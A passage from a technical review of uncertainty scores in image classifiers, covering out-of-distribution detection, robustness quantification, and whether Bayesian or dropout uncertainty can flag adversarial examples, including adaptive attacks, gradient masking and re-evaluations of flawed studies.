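| MNIST | Random noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Random noise | 0.62 | – | 0.67 |

Subtracting 0.5 from the value and doubling the result gives roughly the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches, averaged over this range. A value of 0.53 therefore means about 6%, so the best of these methods missed most of the noise when the familiar data were handwritten digits. However, five networks with dropout caught nearly all the noise when the familiar data were CIFAR-10 images.

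The ordinary AUC can hide this because false-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's width. If a detector caught 10% of unfamiliar inputs at those rates and 99% at all higher ones, its AUC would be 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Similarly, the MNIST detector with dropout performed well on noise down to a false-positive rate of about 1%, below which its detection rate dropped to around 10%.

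Plain ensembles did worst here, although they did best in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison. The two studies measured different things. Everett and colleagues also used half as many networks, trained them for only ten passes through the data, and included FGSM-attacked images in the plain ensemble's training. Their results strongly support testing at low false-positive rates but are only weak evidence against using ensembles. The unfamiliar inputs were also unaltered, and an attacker could disguise such inputs to lower their scores further.

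### How much could the model change?

An uncertainty score has to estimate how wrong the model might be, which is hardest when the data have shifted by an unknown amount. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, instead propose measuring how much one could alter the model before its prediction changed. A prediction that stays the same under large alterations is more likely to be right even if the model is somewhat wrong.

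Their method applies to generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability p(c, f) of a class c and a set of features f. They replace p with the mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution, and look for the smallest ε that can change the prediction. The worst q puts all its probability on the second most likely class with the same features. If the two leading classes have joint probabilities p₁ and p₂, the prediction changes when

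(1 − ε)p₁ = (1 − ε)p₂ + ε

which gives

ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂)

Suppose the joint probabilities of the observed features with each of two classes are 0.03 and 0.01. The classifier's confidence is 0.75 and its robustness is about 0.02. For a rarer set of features, with joint probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the confidence is still 0.75 but the robustness is only 0.0002, because robustness is lower when the features are improbable under the model. A second, local version of the measure alters each component of the model separately and keeps the model's overall structure.

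On artificial data, both robustness measures lost less of their ability to rank predictions than uncertainty scores did when the training set was small or came from a shifted distribution. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) then compared the two measures with six uncertainty scores on 14 real datasets, such as credit applications and medical records. The comparison used average accuracy over all levels of coverage, which is one minus AURC. The table counts the datasets on which each kind of measure came first.

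| Classifier and data | Local robustness | Global robustness | Any uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, normal training data | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Generative forest, normal training data | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 training examples with 20% of feature values corrupted | 9 | 1 | 4 |

Naive Bayes treats the features as independent once the class is known, and a generative forest is a probabilistic model related to the random forest. Local robustness did well for one measure against six, and its lead grew when the data were scarce and shifted. But on a heart-scan dataset with normal training data, it fell well behind, with an average accuracy of 0.89 against 0.95 for the best uncertainty score.

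The two approaches may work best together. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025), neither was clearly better without a shift, but a weighted average of their rankings was usually the best option or a close second. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) alters the model in other ways and gets competitive results, and *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that predict class probabilities directly. The comparisons with uncertainty scores use small datasets with discrete features, so they don't show whether the method would help an image network. Detavernier and De Bock name image classification as a promising next step.

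### What to test before relying on a threshold

1. Collect labelled data from a source that played no part in training, such as another hospital or camera. Measure coverage and selective risk at the threshold already chosen, without adjusting it.
2. Corrupt familiar inputs at several strengths and check whether the model declines more of them as its accuracy falls.
3. Try inputs from unseen classes, including some that closely resemble known ones, as well as random noise.
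4. Decide how many false alarms the staff can handle, and measure what share of unfamiliar inputs the score catches at that rate. With 1,000 familiar inputs, a false-positive rate of 1% depends on just ten of them, so use many more.
5. Look at the worst-performing group of inputs as well as the average.
6. Compare the score with the top probability of a single network, and compare ensembles with other methods that use the same compute.
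7. Keep labelling a random sample of the answered cases once the model is in use, because a score that fails to rise gives no warning of its own.

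## Using the score to flag adversarial examples

The reasons for expecting a high uncertainty score to reveal an attack come down to four claims:

1. Attacked inputs lie away from the natural data.
2. An ideal Bayesian neural network would be unsure about inputs away from its data.
3. Ensembles and dropout sampling come close enough to that ideal.
4. An attacker can't find an input that gets both a wrong answer and a low score.

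The last claim would follow from the other three if they held for every input, but if they hold only for most, an attacker can search for the exceptions.

### Do attacked inputs lie away from the data?

Almost any random arrangement of 784 grey pixels looks like static. Researchers picture the few arrangements that look like digits as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. Moving an image along this surface might change a digit's slant, while moving it off the surface might add specks that no pen would make. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that attacks push images off the manifold, because attacks change the model's answer without changing anything meaningful in the picture.

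Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, found some support for this with artificial digits. They generated the digits from a model that let them calculate how probable each image was, then attacked an ordinary classifier. The images became less probable as the attack went on, even while they still looked like the originals.

But adversarial examples can also lie within the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two spheres that share a centre in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on, and every point on either sphere is equally natural. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, moving the point back onto its sphere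 after each step so that it never left the data, and still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that almost all of a sphere's surface in 500 dimensions lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Suppose a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from everything else if they all sit in one cap around a pole, but even that cap has to reach nearly to the equator to cover 1% of the surface. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

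Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With n = 500, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance.

A detector that measures only how natural an input looks would miss these errors. The spheres example shows that adversarial inputs can lie within the data distribution, but it doesn't establish that attacks on photographs do.

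An uncertainty score might still catch such attacks, because models that fit the same training data can disagree about other points on the spheres. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) tested this idea with a simple classifier, logistic regression on the squared coordinates, trained on 1,000 points. For each method, they searched the spheres for the point where the wrong class got the highest probability.

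| Method | Average probability of the right class on ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| One best-fitting model | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 models trained on random resamples | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Accurate posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Accurate sampling with a better prior | 1.000 | 0.341 |

Accurate sampling raised the model's uncertainty on the attacked points while leaving it fairly low elsewhere. The better prior let the model learn that all 500 weights should be similar, as they are for a spherical boundary. With that prior, the search found no point that the model misclassified.

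The resampled ensemble failed because its members made the same mistakes. Points that fooled one such ensemble also fooled a new one trained the same way. This result is only weak evidence against deep ensembles, which get their variety from random starting weights. Logistic regression has only one best fit, so random starts would make no difference.

### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith proved that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. They count an input as adversarial only if the model gives one class a probability above 1 − ε (0.9 when ε = 0.1), where ε is a confidence margin, not the perturbation budget.

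- **The right invariances.** A model is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its output, as when someone shifts a digit slightly to the left. The model must be invariant to every change that leaves the true label alone. It must also give the correct label a probability of 1 on every training example and on every version of it that such changes can produce.
- **Doubt away from the data.** Around each of these examples is a zone in which the model stays confident. Outside all the zones, the mutual information must be higher than the entropy of the prediction (1 − ε, ε), which is 0.325 nats for ε = 0.1.

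For two classes, the proof is short:

1. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so every example has a zone around it, however small, in which the prediction stays above 0.9.
2. Inside a zone, the model gives the same label as the example at its centre, which the proof takes to be correct.
3. Outside the zones, the mutual information is above 0.325. Entropy is never lower than mutual information, so it is above 0.325 too, and the top probability must be below 0.9.
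4. Every input is either inside a zone or outside them all, so the model never makes a confident mistake.

Without the first condition, a model could avoid adversarial examples by declining to classify anything except its training images. On the spheres, the relevant invariance is to rotation. A Bayesian network with this invariance built in could learn the whole task from one point on each sphere, whereas one without it would decline to classify most new points. An ordinary network with the invariance built in would classify both spheres correctly but might be confident about points far from either sphere.

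The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since a model that is unsure wherever it might be wrong can't be confidently wrong. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove that any such network exists. Real networks don't fully meet either condition. Nobody can list every change to a photograph that leaves its label the same, and disagreement between sampled models doesn't always increase as inputs get farther from the data, as the example of the 50 kg sheep showed.

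Gal and Smith used HMC to see how close a real network could get. They attacked it with the momentum iterative method, which is similar to PGD but carries over part of each step's direction into the next. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the attack changed 14% of the HMC network's labels, and random noise of the same size changed 10%. On an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% of the labels and the noise changed 3%. With changes of up to 0.2, the attack changed 32% of the HMC network's labels and 97% of the ordinary network's.

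However, the attack used the gradient of only one newly sampled network at each step, and averaging the gradients of many samples might work better. Feng and colleagues later found that even HMC networks are highly vulnerable.

### Regions of false confidence

Since HMC is rarely practical, a detector has to use a method like dropout. Smith and Gal looked for places where dropout's uncertainty estimate is wrongly low. They used an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image to two numbers, which serve as its coordinates on a flat map. They then turned points all over the map back into images and calculated the dropout network's mutual information for each one.

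The score was sensible close to the real digits. Farther away, the map had "holes" where the network was confident about nonsense images, such as the shape it classified as a 2. Gal and Smith found no such holes when they drew the same kind of map with HMC.

An attacker can exploit these holes without using gradients. The attacker queries the model for its uncertainty at each point of a grid on the map, picks points that are far from the training data but have low uncertainty, and turns them back into images. In a small trial with 15 images, the model gave 76% of the resulting images a confidence above 0.9, compared with 60% for FGSM. A service that shows users its uncertainty scores would therefore give attackers the information they need for this search.

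Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, made attacks less successful and easier to detect. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the momentum attack changed 37% of a single dropout network's labels and 26% of a four-network ensemble's. With changes of up to 0.175, it still changed most labels, 91% for the single network and 79% for the ensemble. On photographs of cats and dogs, the AUC for detecting attacks by mutual information was 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five.

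### Do the attacker's gradients cancel out?

Another argument for Bayesian networks is that averaging over the posterior can cancel the gradients an attacker would use. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, consider the limit of unlimited data and very large networks. Every network in the posterior then fits the data perfectly, so its loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold, and any remaining gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. For each such network, another makes the same predictions on the data but has the opposite gradient. If the prior doesn't favour either network, the two gradients cancel in the average over the posterior.

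Suppose images have two pixels and the second is always 0 in natural images. Training doesn't constrain that pixel's weight, so a network with a weight of +10 is as plausible as one with −10. Take an image for which both networks give the right class a logit 2 higher than the wrong one, so the right class has a probability of 0.88. An attacker who knew the weight was +10 would lower the second pixel. If the attacker has to fool both networks together, their gradients for that pixel cancel and don't indicate whether to raise or lower it.

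The average prediction can still change once the image moves away from the starting point. If the attacker raises the second pixel by 0.5 anyway, the logit gaps become 7 and −3, and the average probability of the right class falls to 0.52. But the networks now disagree, with a mutual information of 0.59 nats out of a possible 0.69, so in this ideal case a detector using the uncertainty score would flag the image.

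Real networks only approximate this limit, and Carbone and colleagues say there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) add that the 2020 paper proved that the opposite network exists but only conjectured that the average gradient could vanish. They prove this second step for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the data manifold is flat, but the manifold of natural images is probably curved.

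Carbone and colleagues also tested real networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, and each gradient was averaged over 250 networks sampled from the posterior. The random attack raised or lowered each pixel by 0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Data and method | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
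| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Carbone and colleagues take these results as evidence that gradients are of little use against Bayesian networks, but the results don't show that the networks are safe. On MNIST with HMC, random changes caused errors on 15% of the images, while PGD with the same budget caused errors on only 3%, so PGD missed many errors it could have found.

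High confidence can also make a gradient tiny. When the probability of a class is very close to 1, the loss is almost flat and the computer may round its gradient to zero. Bekasov and Murray had this problem with their own attack on a single model and solved it by following the gradient of the logit instead. Bortolussi and colleagues did try attacks that use no gradients and found that Bayesian networks were still much more robust than ordinary ones.

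The theory covers attacks that try to raise the average loss, but not attacks that also try to lower the uncertainty score, which has a different gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues themselves note that specially designed attacks easily fool detectors based on a Bayesian network's uncertainty.

### The detection experiments of 2017 and 2018

Feinman and colleagues built a detector from two measurements. One was the variance of the predictions over 50 dropout runs. The other was a density estimate, which shows whether the network's internal features for an image resemble those of the class it chose:

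K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the training images of the predicted class, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A logistic regression combined the two measurements into one score to separate attacked images from both clean images and images with random noise about as large as the attack. The AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on the SVHN house numbers.

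The results for individual attacks show how much the dropout variance contributed.

| Attack | MNIST: variance rose | CIFAR-10: variance rose | CIFAR-10: AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 0.722 |
| Repeated FGSM, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% | 0.811 |
| Repeated FGSM, continuing well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 0.954 |
| Saliency-map attack, which changes few pixels | 98.7% | 93.5% | 0.915 |
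| Carlini–Wagner attack, few-pixel version | 98.5% | 92.9% | 0.922 |

"Variance rose" gives the share of attacked images with a higher variance than the original. When the attack on CIFAR-10 kept going after the label had changed, the variance rose for only 4% of the images. The attack had made the network confident in a wrong label, so its predictions varied little across dropout samples. The detector still caught most of these images because the density estimate fell for 98.8% of them. It did better against this attack than against any other on CIFAR-10, even though dropout variance did worst here.

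The logistic regression was also trained on examples of the same attacks used in the test, so its AUC may overstate how well it would detect attacks it wasn't trained on.

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) attacked MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, using ten dropout runs per image. Under FGSM, an ordinary network became confidently wrong, but the predictive entropy of the dropout networks rose with the size of the change. Another attack pushed other digits towards the class "0" in small steps. The dropout networks were still fairly unsure after 40 steps, and by the time they became confident, the image looked like a zero. Li and Gal warned that attacks designed to make the smallest possible change might stay close to the data.

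Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, ran FGSM against four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, averaging over 100 sampled networks to get each gradient. The attack quickly reduced accuracy, but as it got stronger, predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks that disagreed with the majority all rose. These measures rose in much the same way with added random noise, which Rawat and colleagues took as a sign that the networks treat attacked images as lying away from the data. However, one of the four networks was highly confident about some images of pure noise.

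Both MNIST studies showed that scores tend to rise under attack, but neither measured how many attacks a threshold would catch. Smith and Gal measured detection on photographs of cats and dogs, which are more realistic than digits. They replaced the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet with a dropout layer and a new output layer, then ran the network 20 times on each image with dropout on. As in Feinman and colleagues' test, the unattacked images included some with random noise. The table shows the results for the smaller of two perturbation budgets.

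| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Repeated FGSM | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Mutual information was the only score that did better than chance, and it barely did so against FGSM. Its AUC was 0.50 when only the FGSM attacks that changed the label were counted. Its best result, 0.73, is well below Feinman and colleagues' figures, although the data and detectors were different.

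Entropy did so badly because the attacks made the model more confident than it was on ordinary photographs. An AUC of 0.07 means an attacked image had lower entropy than an unattacked one in 93% of pairs. A detector that flagged *low* entropy would have scored 0.93, far better than mutual information. But it would be a poor defence because it would reject the model's most confident predictions, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack a little earlier.

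Smith and Gal hoped that better approximations to the posterior would make models harder to fool, though they didn't claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. Feng and colleagues' later re-evaluation greatly weakens the support for that hope.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would perform poorly if attacks were rarer than the 1% in the earlier example. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, including 100 attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs.

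| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is a real attack. If checking an alarm takes a minute, the staff would spend about 168 hours finding 95 attacks. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or about one false alarm in the 10,000 images of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set.

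The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million inputs were attacks, the same detector would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. A developer can't count on any particular attack rate, because attackers decide when and how often to attack.

False alarms are less wasteful if the system also uses the score to decide when the model should abstain. Some of the harmless inputs it flags will be ones the model got wrong, which a person would have wanted to review anyway. If the system only responds to alarms by blocking the user, each false alarm blocks a harmless user with no benefit.

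The five attacks that get through also matter, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

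## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows how it works

A detector that catches 95% of existing attacks may catch almost none designed by someone who has studied it. An attacker using a standard method such as PGD tries only to change the predicted label. A high uncertainty score is a side effect, which an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker:

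- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the developer trained it, but not its weights, and has to practise on a copy.

### What an adaptive attack looks for

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and x′ the altered version. The attack succeeds if x′ meets three conditions, where u is the uncertainty score and τ the threshold:

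- The change is within the perturbation budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- The averaged prediction is wrong: arg maxₖ p̄ₖ(x′) ≠ y.
- The detector lets the image through: u(x′) ≤ τ.

Suppose a standard attack changes the label of 90 images out of 100, and the detector flags 72 of those 90, so 18 attacks succeed. An adaptive attack might change 80 labels but get 76 of those 80 images past the detector. Counting only wrong labels would make the adaptive attack look weaker, even though it succeeds far more often.

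With dropout sampling, the prediction and the score both vary from run to run. The attacker can't know which units will be off next time, but an image that fools most versions of the network will probably fool the next one too. The attacker therefore looks for an image that meets the conditions on average across runs. If most versions give the same wrong answer, any score based on their disagreement also falls, so fooling the model often helps the attacker evade the detector.

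### Carlini and Wagner's test of dropout

One of the ten detectors used the dropout variance that Feinman and colleagues proposed. Carlini and Wagner ran the network 30 times per image and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of attacks made with FGSM and the saliency-map method, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

They then used their own stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. When the attacker did not know about the detector, it caught 75% of these attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

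The detector still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack, but this was due to a flaw in the attack rather than the strength of the defence. The attack used a score calculated from probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so its search made little progress. A revised attack aimed to make many dropout versions of the network all choose the same wrong class, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

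The attack needed larger changes to the image when the detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner measured the size of a change, or distortion, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST, the average distortion rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68 with it, close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. A distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

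Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". They argued that an attacker who doesn't know the random choices has to fool many slightly different networks, which is nearly as hard as fooling a network whose weights are secret. On CIFAR-10, attacks that carry over to another network need about four times the distortion anyway. Keeping the weights secret as well added little protection. On MNIST, 90% of attacks made on one dropout network also fooled another trained on different data, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

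Feinman and colleagues' other measurement, the density estimate, had kept their detector working when dropout variance failed, but an attacker who knew about it could evade it. On CIFAR-10, the closest adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. On MNIST, evading the density estimate required an average distortion of 3.81, slightly more than evading dropout did, although Carlini and Wagner write that dropout required the most.

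MNIST also made a detector that looked for unusual patterns of pixels seem more effective than it was. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and the detector was picking up the slight changes that standard attacks made to them. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between attacked and natural images.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Carlini and Wagner's first attempt failed because of a common problem called gradient masking. Attacks like PGD follow the gradient, so they stall if the gradient is zero, random or misleading, even when an adversarial example is close by. Gradient masking makes a model look robust to these attacks without removing any of its errors.

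*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven depended on gradient masking. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, resembles dropout. It randomly switches off units as the network runs, with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random versions of the network at each step and also fixed a numerical fault. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with the usual budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful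 only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers dismissed attacking a larger set of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images, but an attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%.

Adversarial training withstood attack much better. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in Mądry and colleagues' network and could not reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 47%, which is consistent with the original results.

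### Coding errors in the Bayesian studies

No one had yet scrutinized the main claims about Bayesian networks in this way. Feng and colleagues reviewed the public code of four studies and found errors in all of them.

The most common error was applying the softmax function twice. Ordinary classifiers usually pass logits to the attack software, which then applies the softmax. A Bayesian neural network has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax. Applying the softmax again flattens the probabilities. With two classes, (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.73, 0.27), and with ten classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.23. This distorts the loss the attack uses and makes the attack less effective.

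Smith and Gal's detection experiment had two further errors:

- Some layers of the network rescaled each image using averages over the batch it arrived in. The clean, noisy and attacked images were in separate batches, so these averages could reveal which group an image belonged to.
- The code for adding noise cut pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the images used a scale of about 0 to 255. This wiped out most of the picture and made the noisy images look much alike, so their uncertainty was very low.

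The noisy images counted as unattacked, so their low uncertainty scores made the detector appear effective when it was accepting the ruined images and rejecting both clean and attacked ones. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. A stronger attack cut the network's accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. Feng and colleagues measured detection by selective accuracy rather than AUC, so there is no corrected figure for Smith and Gal's AUC of 0.73.

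Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi and colleagues, averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction instead, because that is the prediction the model uses. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average loss by 1.15 but barely changes the averaged prediction, from 0.455 to 0.451. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.5 raises the average loss by only 0.29 but reduces the averaged prediction to 0.255. An attack on the average loss can therefore keep targeting networks it has already fooled, which barely changes the averaged prediction.

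Those networks also produced such large logits that many gradients were rounded to zero. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues had noticed the same thing in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). On MNIST, between 60.6% and 86.6% of the individual networks' gradients had vanished before any averaging, so Carbone and colleagues' theory that opposite gradients cancel can't explain most of the effect.

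The table shows accuracy on MNIST before and after the corrections.

| Method and attack | Originally reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Part of the drop may come from a larger attack budget. Feng and colleagues describe their corrected attack as changing pixels by up to 0.3, while the original experiments allowed 0.1. However, they also tried smaller budgets on their own networks and still found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. They accept Carbone and colleagues' theory for the ideal limit and dispute only that the experiments support it.

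The fourth study, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues in 2021, proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian neural networks robust. Its attack used the gradient of one randomly chosen network and took steps far larger than the whole perturbation budget. Correcting the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 11.4% to 4.2% at a budget of 0.16.

### Four Bayesian methods under a combined attack

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks with HMC, dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference. The last is a newer method that compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They limited the attack's perturbations to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

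PGD alone was enough to make the networks misclassify most images. With the smaller of the two network designs, every Bayesian method was less than 1% accurate on MNIST and less than 7% accurate on Fashion-MNIST. An ordinary network was slightly more accurate, at 1.1% and 8.0%.

For detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and had the model decline to classify those with the highest predictive entropy. They raised the share of declined images from 0% to 99%, measured accuracy on the remaining images at each step, and averaged the results. They say a perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%.

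The two outer figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line, which isn't quite right. If a perfect detector declines 25 of 50 attacked images and keeps all 50 clean ones, accuracy on the remaining 75 is 67%, not the 75% that a straight line would give. The correct limits are about 85% and 15%, so some of the results are even closer to the bottom of the scale.

The table compares PGD, which attacks only the label, with a combined attack that also tries to lower the entropy.

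| Dataset and method | PGD | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% |
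| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 20.8% | 20.1% |

A score below 50% means that the model tends to decline clean images before attacked ones. This happened in most cases even under plain PGD, which is not designed to fool the detector. All the methods scored between 62% and 89% against FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have made detection look effective.

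Feng and colleagues write that every method failed, but HMC scored 60% on MNIST, which is better than chance, while the other three methods scored below 30%. A more accurate posterior might therefore make a better detector, but I wouldn't put much weight on this result. On Fashion-MNIST, even HMC fell below chance. The attack used only ten sampled networks per step, and Feng and colleagues saw no need for more because it was already working. Against dropout on MNIST, the combined attack did slightly worse than PGD, so it wasn't always the strongest available. The 60% is also an average over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many attacks HMC would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

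It is also unclear how close these HMC samples were to the true posterior. The appendix describes a short run on 10,000 training images that reached about 96% accuracy, while the main results list 99.3%. The network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether HMC would make larger networks more robust.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) later used the combined attack to test Bayesian networks with added defences, such as training on a mixture of simulated attacks or cleaning the input before classification. This tests a different claim from the one Feng and colleagues refuted, that Bayesian networks resist attacks without such defences.

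### Why one attack fools several networks

Attacks often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools another. An ensemble may therefore not be harder to fool than dropout, even though independently trained networks disagree more than dropout samples do.

In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with two small networks, few of the smallest possible changes that fooled one network also fooled the other. Larger changes transfer much better. When Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, 98% of attacks on one also fooled the other, at an average distortion of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for fooling just one network.

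Gubri and colleagues explain transfer in terms of uncertainty. An attacker who knows a network's training data and design, but not its weights, can treat the weights as a random draw from the posterior. The change most likely to fool the network is then the one that lowers the probability of the right class on average over that posterior. So the attacker can use the same sampled networks that a defender would use to compute an uncertainty score.

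One experiment sampled networks using a training method that adds noise and repeatedly restarts with large steps. With the same amount of computation, attacks built on these samples fooled an unseen network of the same design more often than attacks built on one ordinary network. The improvement ranged from 1.6 to 82 percentage points. On ImageNet, matching these attacks would have taken an attacker four or five independently trained networks and at least 2.5 times the computation.

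How much networks share their weaknesses depends on how the developer made them. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models, then divide by the number of models in the group. For a group of 20 models, the result is 0.1 if two versions are enough to fool 18 of them, and 0.9 if each of the 18 needs its own version.

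The experiment compared three groups of MNIST classifiers. Classifiers in the first group differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and procedure, and those in the third differed in network design as well. An attacker needed the most separate attacks to fool the third group. A standard deep ensemble resembles the first group, because its members differ in little besides their starting weights. However, the third group included convolutional networks, which may have been harder to fool individually, so variety may not fully explain the result.

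In another experiment, 20 varied networks trained further on labels from a single teacher network. Afterwards, an attacker needed fewer separate attacks to fool 85% of them. Testing each network on its own would not have revealed this change, because each was about as easy to fool as before.

### Combining weak defences

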